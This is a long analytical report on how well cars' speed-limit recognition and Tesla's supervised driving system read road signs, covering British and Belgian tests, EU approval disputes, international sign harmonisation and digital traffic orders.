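A filter that accepted only the speed limits used in a given country would reject a reading of 100 mph in Britain, but it couldn't supply the correct limit. It also wouldn't catch a 40 mph reading on a 70 mph road, since Britain uses both limits. The list of accepted limits would have to change at the border, because Germany has signs for 5 km/h and Malta has signs for 10.

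Autocar reports that, according to Thatcham, the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars, so the results can't show how the rest perform. Neither Autocar nor Awan includes a reply from MG, Tesla or BMW.

### Scoring by distance or by change

Thatcham wants regulators to score the share of limit changes a car displays correctly, as well as the share of distance. Drivers notice an error most easily just after passing a sign, which is also when automatic cruise control brakes or accelerates. On a 400 km route with 100 changes, a car could display the wrong limit for one kilometre after 40 of them and still score 90% by distance.

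But a score based only on changes would miss other serious errors. An MG 5 driver quoted in Which?'s *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’* joined the M1 motorway after some roadworks and drove 40 miles while the car still showed 40 mph. That is one missed change over 64 km. With this error on the same imaginary route, the car would score 99% by changes but only 84% by distance, which fails under EU rules. Using both scores would catch both kinds of error.

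The EU rules already include tests of individual signs, which Awan doesn't mention. But those tests require as few as six signs in good condition, too few to reliably detect a car that gets one speed-limit change in ten wrong. Such a car would have about a 53% chance of getting all six signs right (0.9⁶), if the errors were independent and the signs were typical.

Thatcham also argues that drivers who keep seeing wrong limits will switch the system off. In a survey reported in Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars*, 46% of drivers said they turned speed assistance off at least some of the time. Wrong limits may be one reason, but correct warnings can also annoy drivers who want to go faster.

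Better evidence on how often drivers switch the system off should exist, because the European Commission requires manufacturers to report how much driving takes place with it on and off, and how often drivers override the limit. Approval authorities had to send the Commission the combined figures in July 2024 and at least every six months for the following two years.

### Combining the camera and the map

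Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, says the hybrid version of the MG ZS combines speed limits from a map with live camera images to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs. The ZS made the most errors in Thatcham's test, and if the tested car had the same system, it was already using both sources.

Accuracy depends on how the software combines the camera and the map. Suppose the camera is right at 90% of speed-limit changes and the map at 95%, and their errors are independent. Both are then right 85.5% of the time, both are wrong 0.5% of the time, and only one is right the other 14%. Always using the map would give 95% accuracy, and picking the right source every time they disagree would raise that to 99.5%.

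A fixed order of priority between the camera and the map would not always give the correct speed limit. The camera is usually the better source at new roadworks, because the map may not contain the temporary limit. If the camera detects a sign on a side road, however, that sign applies to different traffic, and the map is more reliable. The software has to identify the situation, perhaps from orange cones or the direction the sign is facing.

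The map also goes out of date. Manufacturers must keep the system as accurate as the approval test requires for at least 14 years after building the car. They must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, but may charge a reasonable fee after that. An owner who skips the updates could see outdated limits for years, although the camera should correct some of them.

### Sorting the errors by cause

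The published results contain little evidence that national sign designs cause recognition errors. British speed limits use the same red-ringed disc as the rest of Europe, and neither Autocar nor Awan blames an error on the appearance of a sign. *Vicky Parrott on car safety systems* describes a car that read 30 mph as 80, but that looks more like an ordinary confusion of two similar digits than a problem with the British design.

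Signs meant for other traffic are a more likely cause of some errors. Parrott reports that two cars from different manufacturers misinterpreted a 10 mph limit for vehicles inside motorway roadworks as the limit for the motorway itself. Some of the 10 mph readings in Thatcham's tests may have had the same cause. In the forum thread *Four months in and things going wrong* (RCK49), another MG S5 owner complains that the camera picks up lower limits from signs at side junctions.

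The person who started that thread had a different problem. The car showed only dashes where the national limit of 60 or 70 mph applied. Britain marks this implicit limit with a white disc and a black diagonal stripe, without a number, so the software needs the road type to display the limit. Speed-camera warnings had stopped at the same time. Both functions probably rely on the car's location data, which suggests a fault with the map or positioning rather than with sign recognition.

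The MG 5 on the M1 apparently kept the last speed limit it had read. It may have missed a sign ending that limit, or there may not have been one. With a map, the car could have identified the road as a motorway, but the driver's account doesn't show whether it had one.

Hyde reports that the Tesla had problems with map data on rural roads and with LED signs. LED signs can flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure may capture one while part of the number is dark. The European Commission therefore specifies that electronic signs in its catalogue should refresh at least 1,000 times a second. It is not known whether the British signs the Tesla had problems with met that figure.

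These tests provide the least information about errors caused by damaged or hidden signs. The EU drive excludes hidden signs, and the press accounts of Thatcham's results don't give a separate figure for them. Reports from individual drivers can show that a type of error occurs, but not how common it is.

A road test that records only the number on the dashboard can't distinguish all the possible causes of an error. A wrong 40 could come from a misread sign, an old map, or software that received the right limit from one source but used the other. A tester would need to record the camera and map readings separately, or control one of them. The EU test with signs missing from the map controls the map data, so an outdated entry for a sign can't be the only reason the car gets it wrong.

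### Euro NCAP's broader test

According to Autocar, Euro NCAP's earlier method combined a 60-mile drive on mixed roads with tests on a track. Euro NCAP rated speed assistance as "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, although the MG and the i5 were 16 percentage points apart at changes of speed limit in Thatcham's tests.

Euro NCAP also looks at abilities that the EU test largely leaves out. In Euro NCAP's separate grading of assisted driving (2024), the BMW i5 scored 19.4 out of 25 points for speed assistance. The grading has entries for conditional speed limits, road features and local hazards. It also records that the car had reached the new speed by the time it got to a fixed or variable sign, whereas EU rules allow a car another two seconds after the sign just to determine the limit.

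Which? reported that Euro NCAP planned to add real-world driving to its tests from January 2026, partly to stop manufacturers from designing systems just to pass the test. According to Autocar, the driving would cover about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries. This is nearly five times the length of the EU drive, and the car would be much more likely to encounter unfamiliar national signs. Separate results for each country could show where the same car does worse, although roads, maps and the frequency of limit changes would differ as well as signs.

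## Tesla's driver assistance in Belgium

Speed assistance warns the driver or limits the car's speed, but a person still does the driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and chooses the speed while the driver watches, so a wrong limit can affect how fast the car goes as well as the limit shown on the screen. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested FSD on streets with low limits. The car often recognised a 30 km/h sign but then displayed a limit of 50 km/h.

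### Approval in the Netherlands and Flanders

FSD uses eight cameras and a neural network that has learned to drive by imitating people. *Article 39*, Tesla's collection of evidence for European regulators, classes FSD as driver assistance, so the driver has to supervise it constantly and remains responsible.

EU law lets a national authority approve technology that doesn't fit the existing rules if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD this kind of approval on 10 April 2026, according to its Finnish counterpart, Traficom (2026). Other member states could then recognise the Dutch approval on their own roads before the EU voted.

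Tesla had asked for several exemptions from the United Nations rules on driver assistance, including permission to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the surrounding traffic. Traficom describes two functions that allow this. With the contextual speed setting, the car adapts to other traffic if the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. With the speed offset, the driver could let the car go up to 50% above the detected limit.

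RDW tested FSD for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, wanted a further 5,000 km of testing on Belgian roads, which Tesla had finished by 5 June, according to *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests* (Alvarez, 2026). The Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, then approved the system. She argued in The Brussels Times' *Flanders approves use of self-driving Teslas on public roads* (2026) that a shortened test was enough to assess how Belgian roads and traffic rules differ from Dutch ones. OECD's *Tesla FSD Approved in Flanders Despite Safety Warnings and Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, is less favourable and mentions internal safety warnings and limited local testing.

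### The rules in Brussels

Brussels is a separate region and has a lower general speed limit than most Belgian towns. According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, the limit is 30 km/h, with exceptions of 50 or 70 on certain major roads and 20 in residential zones. The region's figures show that half of its roads had a limit of 30 or lower in 2020, and 90% in 2021.

When no speed sign is in view, a car in Brussels usually has to default to 30 km/h, instead of the 50 km/h it would use in most other Belgian towns. In a signed 30 km/h zone, it also has to keep that limit after every turn.

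Cars may use Belgian cycle streets, but the speed limit is 30 km/h and drivers may not overtake cyclists. Besides keeping to the limit, the software has to recognise the street as a cycle street and apply the overtaking ban along its whole length.

### Three days in July

Johanna.be drove one Model 3 for about 400 km over three days. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car ran FSD version 14.2.2.6 in Standard mode, with the speed offset at zero and the contextual speed setting off. The group had therefore disabled both functions meant to let the car exceed a detected limit.

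| Type of street | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h segments in Brussels | 29 | Over the limit on 16 (55%) |
| Residential zones, limit 20 km/h | 12 | Over the limit in 5 (42%) |
| Cycle streets, limit 30 km/h | 6 | Correct limit displayed in none |

News reports often misstate the speeds. The Reuters story *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) and Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026) both give 44 km/h as the car's average speed. According to Carscoops, the group averaged the car's highest speeds on each of the 16 segments where it exceeded the limit, so the figure doesn't reflect how long the car held those speeds. Landymore also says the car cruised at 50 km/h, but that was the speed limit shown on the screen.

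The peak speeds are still worrying, because a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited in johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026).

The car displayed too high a speed limit on roughly 90% of the tested segments, more often than it drove too fast. If that share holds for the 29 segments in Brussels, the display was wrong on about 26 of them, including at least 13 of the 16 where the car drove too fast. The other errors would include at least ten segments where traffic, bends or parked cars may have kept the car within 30 km/h.

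On the cycle streets, FSD repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. Elsewhere it was generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists and chose the test roads itself. Even if the 29 segments had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 55% would be about 18 percentage points. The test is good evidence that the fault exists and recurs, but it can't show how often the fault occurs across Brussels or in other cars and software versions.

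### Why 30 became 50

In many of these cases, the camera apparently detected the 30 km/h sign, since the screen briefly showed it before the displayed limit went back to 50. These were therefore interpretation errors, which more photographs of Belgian speed signs would probably not fix. Where 30 never appeared on the screen, the car may have failed to detect the sign.

One possible cause is that the software treats the zone sign as an ordinary speed limit, which lapses at the next intersection. The display should then change at that intersection. The published accounts don't include the distance between the sign and the change, or whether there was an intersection in between. If the display changed in the middle of a block, the software must have dropped the limit for some other reason.

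An outdated map could also have contributed to the errors, but it is unlikely to explain all of them unless the group happened to choose mostly streets whose limit had changed. A map that was correct in 2020 would have the wrong limit on only about 44% of the roads that now have a limit of 30 or lower (40 of every 90), and the display was wrong about twice as often as that.

A general assumption that Belgian towns have a limit of 50 km/h fits the figures better, because it would be wrong on nearly every 30 km/h street in Brussels. The EU's catalogue for speed assistance makes the same simplification for the Belgian town sign. But the assumption wouldn't explain why the software gave up a limit it had just read. The software may have two faults, dropping the 30 soon after the sign and then falling back on 50.

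Matching the speed of other traffic is the weakest explanation. It doesn't account for the number on the screen, the contextual setting was off, and according to johanna.be the speeds were even higher when traffic flowed freely. Still, a network that imitates people may have learned that they usually drive at 40 or 45 on a wide city street, whatever the posted limit. The speeds alone can't rule this out. A car obeying a limit of 50 might also produce peaks averaging 44 km/h.

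Separate records of the camera and map readings would help to distinguish these causes, as with the cars tested in Britain. Repeating the drive on a street with an ordinary 30 km/h disc instead of a zone sign would show whether the zone sign was the problem. Tesla could do much of this from its own logs.

The cause of FSD's errors on cycle streets is harder to determine. In a passage that Landymore quotes, the group concludes that FSD neither recognises these streets nor responds to them properly. Its attempts to overtake support the second claim but don't establish the first, because a car would behave the same way whether it had no class for the sign or identified the sign but had no rule against overtaking.

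### Tesla's figures

Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' questions about the test. Earlier in September, it had released a study that, according to Claims Journal, concluded that cars using FSD travel at the speed of the surrounding traffic and don't speed excessively.

Tesla makes a similar case in its evidence for regulators, with a study of 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median speed of surrounding vehicles, and in 99.9% no faster than the fastest of them.

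These figures don't refute the Belgian findings. The samples include only drives on which the car exceeded the limit it had *detected*. If the software counted 50 km/h as the detected limit in Brussels, a drive that peaked at 44 could not have entered the sample. Under Tesla's comparison with other traffic, a car doing 44 in a 30 km/h zone also passes if everyone else is doing 45, even though it is over the legal limit.

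Tesla also drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. It scored an encounter as a pass if the safety driver didn't have to intervene. On "living streets", where pedestrians have priority, FSD passed 196 of 199 encounters, or 98.5%. In Johanna.be's residential zones, which are similar, it kept to the speed limit in only seven of 12.

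The difference in method probably explains much of this gap. Tesla's drivers were supposed to intervene to prevent traffic violations, but a driver might well let the car drive at 25 km/h instead of 20, which a speed measurement would catch. The company also drove each route between 32 and 184 times, so the 199 tests may cover only a handful of streets. Its results summary has no separate figure for 30 km/h zones. Under the test description, the car should "safely overtake or yield" on roads with many cyclists, but overtaking cyclists on a Belgian cycle street is illegal even when done safely.

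### Who is responsible for a wrong display

The Flemish transport ministry stood by its approval. Its spokesman, Xavier Lesenne, told Reuters that FSD is a learning system that adapts over time, and that the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must be ready to correct it. He added that Tesla's data show significant potential to prevent accidents. According to Claims Journal, RDW replied that it would consider the report in its monitoring and that conclusions require a thorough evaluation of all the information and context.

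Lesenne is right about the law but assumes that the driver can tell when the car is wrong. A Brussels resident may know that the limit is 30, but a visitor from Antwerp who missed the zone sign will see 50 on the screen and have no reason to brake. Johanna.be compares the display to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver" that 50 is allowed.

Lesenne describes the system as one that learns, so a later software version may well fix the error. Until then, the error weakens the supervision on which the approval depends.

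### The speed margin and the EU vote

Johanna.be sent its report to RDW and the Flemish ministry on 7 September and published it on 24 September, hoping to influence an EU vote expected on 6 October. The vote didn't take place. Loupia (2026) reported in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* that the committee of member states set aside only 25 minutes for further discussion.

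The debate centred on the functions that Johanna.be had switched off. Sweden's transport agency had been "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla let FSD exceed posted limits, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026). In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, asked the EU to reject two speed functions and argued that the speed offset was unlawful. Germany's transport minister, however, backed fast approval across the EU, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026).

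In November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the car may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

The smaller margin reduces deliberate speeding, but it does much less for a driver whose car has the wrong limit. These are the highest speeds the offset would allow on a street where the true limit is 30 km/h:

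| Limit the software uses | No offset | 10% offset | 50% offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| 50 km/h | 50 | 55 | 75 |

A car using the wrong limit with no offset may go faster than it could using the right limit with the old 50% margin. Johanna.be's car had no offset, so the November change would not have prevented the speeding it recorded.

The wrong limits also weaken one of the reasons for having an offset. Traficom explains that drivers were supposed to need it when the system misidentified a limit and would otherwise travel too slowly. In Brussels the system's limits were too high, so using the offset would have raised the car's speed further above the real limit.

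Member states may now vote on Tesla's system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The committee's draft agenda explicitly mentions a possible vote for the first time, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). Nearly a dozen countries have already followed the Dutch approval. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026). Traficom expects that, after an approval, the EU would spend about two years adapting its general rules, and that all manufacturers could then use the same exemptions.

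### Moving the software to another country

Tesla prepared FSD for Europe mainly by collecting more driving data. Trained operators manually drove nearly two million miles to produce examples for the network, and FSD drove about another million miles in tests. Tesla gives separate totals for eight countries, not including Belgium. More than half of the manual miles were driven outside those eight, so the network may have been trained on Belgian roads as well. Tesla says it didn't train FSD on the fixed test routes, which makes them a fair test of how well it handles unfamiliar streets.

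A network can learn how people drive through Dutch and Italian roundabouts if it sees enough examples. The Brussels limit is harder to learn this way, because a Brussels street with a limit of 30 km/h may look just like an Antwerp street with a limit of 50 km/h, and because many of the drivers the network imitates will be speeding. According to newmobility.news, officials in Sweden and Finland have a broader worry that Tesla's training data come disproportionately from California.

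A team at the University of Queensland (2026) spent 100 days with FSD on Australian roads and had to intervene more than 90% of the time at speed limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those near schools. On one drive, the car slowed down for a school zone in the evening, when the limit was not in force. As in Brussels, the car responded to the right number but got the rule wrong, in this case by driving too slowly.

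In Tesla's European tests, by contrast, safety drivers intervened in only three of 652 school-zone encounters. Both figures count interventions, but differences in signs, software versions or drivers could explain the gap. Some of the European school zones may also have had all-day limits, which the car could follow without knowing the time.

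## Proposals to make signs and rules easier for machines to read

So far, most remedies for misread signs have changed the car, through more training photographs, better maps or a table of national rules. Governments can also make national signs more alike, make signs easier to see without changing their designs, or publish each rule as data so that cars depend less on the signs.

### The expert group on road signs

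UNECE set up a group of experts on road signs in 2013 to review the Vienna Convention and the European Agreement. The group first met in 2014, according to the explanatory memorandum in UNECE's *Muutosehdotukset vuoden 1968 liikennemerkkejä ja -opasteita koskevaa yleissopimusta täydentävään eurooppalaiseen sopimukseen* (2024), a Finnish translation of the proposed changes to the Agreement. Governments entered their signs in an online database, and the group compared each sign with the treaty.

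UNECE's *Final report* (2021) lists 39 problems with the treaty texts, none of which concerns machine reading. The UNECE group wanted to remove contradictions, drop signs that nobody seemed to use and make pictograms clearer to people. A contributor to *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals* assumed instead that the revision was meant to help self-driving cars.

The group's verdicts on national signs suggest which "essential characteristics" a redrawn pictogram must keep. The group accepted several different drawings of a handcart and of a tractor. It objected when a sign banning animal-drawn vehicles showed the whole animal but only half the cart, and when a weight-limit sign added a lorry to the number.

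The no-overtaking sign varies between countries. Six countries, including Austria and Sweden, draw a line to represent the road surface. Nigeria puts one car below the other, and Kuwait has a version with the red bar across only one of the cars. The group asked Nigeria to put the cars side by side and Kuwait to stop using that version.

These verdicts are only recommendations, and even a new text of the Convention won't make signs uniform if governments ignore it, as some have ignored its existing drawings. On "no right turn", Austria and Switzerland slope the red bar the opposite way from the Convention's design, and Finland does the same on "no left turn". The group considered these signs a breach of the Convention, to which all three countries had been parties for more than 27 years when the group adopted its report.

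The Convention also directs countries to seek regional agreements when choosing between permitted designs. The group found that nobody had established what such an agreement is or how to reach one, and it passed the question to its parent body, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety.

### What the revision does for a classifier

The most useful change for machines is probably to abolish the red-rimmed mandatory sign, which looks so much like a prohibition sign. The group also recommended signs to mark the end of several mandatory rules, such as the requirement for cyclists to use a cycle track. Software could then detect the end of a rule instead of having to infer it.

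Other recommendations would make small details easier to see by enlarging arrowheads and the digits on axle-weight and length limits, and by adding a space between a number and its unit. The vehicles drawn on about 40 signs would also become simpler and more modern. This should help people, but there is less reason to expect it to help machines, because the Austrian-German experiment found that none of the pictogram designs it tested was harder for them to learn.

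The group also mentioned an electronic version of the Convention, e-CoRSS. It wanted the treaty to show only a few examples of intersection warnings and e-CoRSS to provide the rest. In the group's draft, only the annexes on signs and markings are integral parts of the treaty, so a drawing that appeared only in e-CoRSS would probably have no legal force of its own.

An electronic catalogue could still help developers if it showed the signs every party actually uses, which the declarations to the United Nations don't. Compiling one would take a lot of work. The group's own database covered fewer than half of today's parties, and Croatia, France and Italy had each entered the wrong drawing for at least one sign.

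### Why countries resist

Chile rejected the revision partly because it had concerns about the safety of particular designs and had been excluded from the technical talks. It also doubted that the amendment procedure could lawfully be used to replace a whole treaty, according to the United Nations' *Chile* (2025). Earlier amendments had identified specific provisions, while this one replaced nearly everything and left countries less room to negotiate. Chile still had some influence on the result, because the group based its new pictogram for a level crossing with gates on a Chilean sign.

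The Dutch objection should be temporary. In the United Nations' *Netherlands (Kingdom of the): Notification of Non-Acceptance* (2025), the government promises to accept the amendments once it has completed its domestic procedure. Under the rules the United Nations quotes, the amendments would apply to the Netherlands six months after that acceptance.

Countries that accept the new text can still keep some of their own practices. Lithuania, which helped to propose the text, made four reservations. These include its modern train and a plate with a green arrow that lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, according to the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2026). The United Nations' *Switzerland* (2026) says that Switzerland reserved the right to count other vehicles, including four-wheeled ones, as mopeds. A Swiss sign banning mopeds could therefore apply to more vehicles than the same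 sign elsewhere.

Neither Chile nor the Netherlands gave cost as a reason, although replacing signs is plainly expensive. The expense depends heavily on how long a country has to do it. Suppose a country must replace a million signs at 200 euros each, including labour. Doing it all at once would cost 200 million euros. But if signs last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, three quarters of them will wear out during the 15-year transition anyway. The country would replace the other 250,000 an average of two and a half years early, wasting an eighth of their value:

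250,000 × €200 × 2.5/20 = €6.25 million.

The prices are invented, but the comparison shows why a long transition is appealing. The drawback is that most parties may keep their old signs until 2041.

Harmonisation works best on signs that give the same rule but look different from country to country. It can also remove look-alikes with different meanings, as it does with the red-rimmed mandatory sign. It does little about speed limits that depend on national or regional law, such as the general limit in Brussels. The United States, Japan and Ireland aren't parties to the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, so its rules don't bind them.

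### The American guidance on automated vehicles

The eleventh edition of the MUTCD adds a Part 5 on automated vehicles, which does not change sign designs. The second chapter of Part 5 covers signs, markings, signals, roadworks, railway crossings and bicycle facilities, according to the contents list in *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*, from Wisconsin's transport department.

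According to the section on signs in a draft of Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2024), a sign's location, condition, design, uniformity and consistent use all affect how well a driving system can find and understand it. Even a perfectly designed sign is a problem if it is behind a branch or if a city uses it differently from its neighbours.

None of this is binding on road authorities. The manual labels the passage on signs "Support", which means it only provides information. TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that the part "does not require agencies to use these provisions". MnLTAP's *Signs of the times* describes Part 5 of Minnesota's manual, which took effect in January 2026, as general guidance. WisDOT goes a little further and encourages agencies to adopt policies that take machine vision into account.

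The binding rules that help cameras, such as those on reflective signs and reserved shapes, are elsewhere in the manual, and FHWA wrote them for people.

### The European directive

Article 6c of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1936* (2019) requires member states to "pay specific attention" to how easily drivers and assistance systems can detect and read signs and markings. The European Commission had proposed a stronger duty, quoted by World Highways, to ensure that drivers and assistance systems could recognise signs "easily and reliably". The adopted wording is harder to enforce because a government can show that it paid attention by adding a line to an inspection form, without showing that its signs are readable.

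The directive's other provisions on signs vary in force:

| Provision | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Pay attention to machine readability | Binding on member states |
| Take common European specifications into account | Binding once such specifications exist |
| Adopt common specifications | Up to the Commission |
| Check the position, size and colour of signs during targeted inspections | Optional |

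Common specifications could turn the vague duty to keep signs readable into measurable limits, such as how faded a sign may become before an authority must replace it. The directive gave an expert group until June 2021 to assess the idea. The group had to consult UNECE and consider the weather, the interaction between sensors and roads, and maintenance costs. The European Commission's *Study on common specifications for road markings and road signs* gathered evidence for this work. Any specifications would govern how signs are kept readable, and the directive leaves traffic law to the member states.

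The directive covers the trans-European road network, motorways and other primary roads outside towns, and some rural roads built with EU money. A country may add more roads. Unless Belgium has done so, the directive does not cover most of the Brussels streets where Johanna.be tested Tesla's system.

The European Union required member states to inspect the covered network by 2024 and report on its safety by 31 October 2025. The Commission must publish its own report by 31 October 2027, and may then suggest changes to the law.

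Better sign upkeep reduces errors that training the recognition software cannot fix. Suppose leaves or dirt hide 2% of speed-limit signs. On a 400 km drive with 100 changes of limit, a camera would miss about two of those changes. Careful placement could also prevent some interpretation errors. If an authority turns a side-road sign so that it faces only the side road, cameras in cars on the main road are less likely to detect it.

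But this approach does not remove the differences between countries' signs. Even in perfect condition, Ireland's rural speed-limit sign has no number on it, and Brazil's sign reserving a lane for bicycles looks like Germany's sign banning them.

### From an English council to the car

A third approach gives the car the rule directly, so it does not have to interpret a picture. England is building such a scheme for traffic regulation orders, the legal documents with which authorities set speed limits, make streets one-way or restrict parking. Most of these orders are on paper. The government's guidance page, *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service*, describes a digital version as an extract of the legal order that anyone can retrieve through a programming interface.

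To lower the speed limit on a street from 30 to 20 mph, a council makes an order under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and puts up new signs. Its staff or a contractor then enter the street, the limit and any conditions in the format set out in the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, and the council sends the record to a central service.

The government's part ends there. A map company would then have to download the record, match it to the right stretch of road on its own map and send the new limit to cars. The car would compare that limit with what its camera detects, and could still show the correct limit if the camera missed the 20 mph sign.

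The service has been open for public testing since autumn 2025 (Huseyin, 2025, *TROs to go digital*), but using it isn't yet compulsory. AppyWay, which sells digitisation services to councils, reported in *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 had created the requirement, but that Parliament still had to approve detailed regulations as of 29 September 2026. Councils would then have about 12 weeks to start using the format for new orders.

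In TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*, a coalition complains that the government's expected date for that step had moved from July 2025 to October and then towards 2026. It also argues that self-driving cars can't obey the rules of the road without such data. That claim is too strong, since cars with cameras and commercial maps already follow most speed limits, but official records would help with the limits they get wrong.

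### Gaps, delays and temporary signs

The 12-week deadline applies to new orders, so older ones may take much longer to appear. If a council changes the limit on 3% of its streets each year, chosen independently each year, about 26% of its streets will have had a new order after ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Until the council digitises the rest, a car can't treat a missing record as proof that no restriction exists.

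Each step between the council and the car can also add a delay. Suppose the council publishes a record a week after the new limit begins, the map company updates its map monthly, and the owner updates the car once a year. The car could then receive the new limit up to 402 days late (7 + 30 + 365), with an average delay of about 200 days. If the council published the order and its starting date before it took effect, the car could store the new limit in advance, which would remove much of this delay. A live connection would remove most of the rest.

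If a clerk attaches the 20 mph limit to the wrong street, every car that relies on the digital record will make the same error there in any weather, which is not true of a camera's mistakes. But one correction fixes the error for all of them. The record is only an extract, so the limit in the legal order still applies when the two disagree.

Temporary signs are the hardest case for a database of speed limits. A crew repairing a burst water main may put out a 30 mph sign before anybody has entered a record. For planned roadworks, the order may cover three months while the crew displays the lower limit for only two weeks. On some motorways, electronic signs change the limit within minutes. A car that relied on the database over its camera would be wrong in each case, so published data can't replace sign recognition.

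Where records are complete and current, however, this approach can deal with every kind of national difference. A record of "20 mph" is the same whether the sign is a disc or a rectangle, and it can't be confused with a ban whose sign looks similar. Records can also cover rules that the classifier has no class for. They can give the limit on a street with no sign if the publisher includes limits set by general law as well as by individual orders.

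But national differences may reappear in the data. The English rules apply to authorities in England, so they wouldn't cover the Welsh part of a drive from Bristol to Cardiff. If other governments publish orders in their own formats, developers will have to write a converter for each one. That is still easier than training a classifier to interpret blurred photographs, because a format has written definitions.

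### Better training as an alternative

Some of these changes may seem unnecessary now that classifiers can learn many national designs at once. A carmaker can retrain a model far faster than governments can amend a treaty, which is a good reason not to redesign signs for machines when they differ only in appearance from country to country.

The argument is weaker for other errors. More photographs can't help a car determine which of two rules applies when the signs look the same, or what the limit is when no sign shows it. They also don't help a Chilean tourist in Germany, who has to learn the local signs. UNECE suggests that governments emphasize abstract signs more in driver education and consider whether people who drive abroad need to know more about foreign signs.

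Older cars are another reason not to rely on training alone. Many older cars on the road predate the EU's rules on speed assistance and may never receive a new classifier. If such a car misreads a foreign sign today, it will probably keep misreading that sign for as long as it is on the road.

But the same cars are also a reason to be careful with redesigns. If a country adopted the simplified vehicle pictograms on the Convention's new signs, a car that can't be retrained might misread them, as models trained on the current Austrian pictograms often misread the proposed ones. Governments can limit the harm by publishing new designs years before they put up the signs, so that developers have time to prepare the cars they can still update. Of the three approaches, only keeping existing signs clean, upright and clear of branches carries no such risk for a car with an old camera and no data connection.
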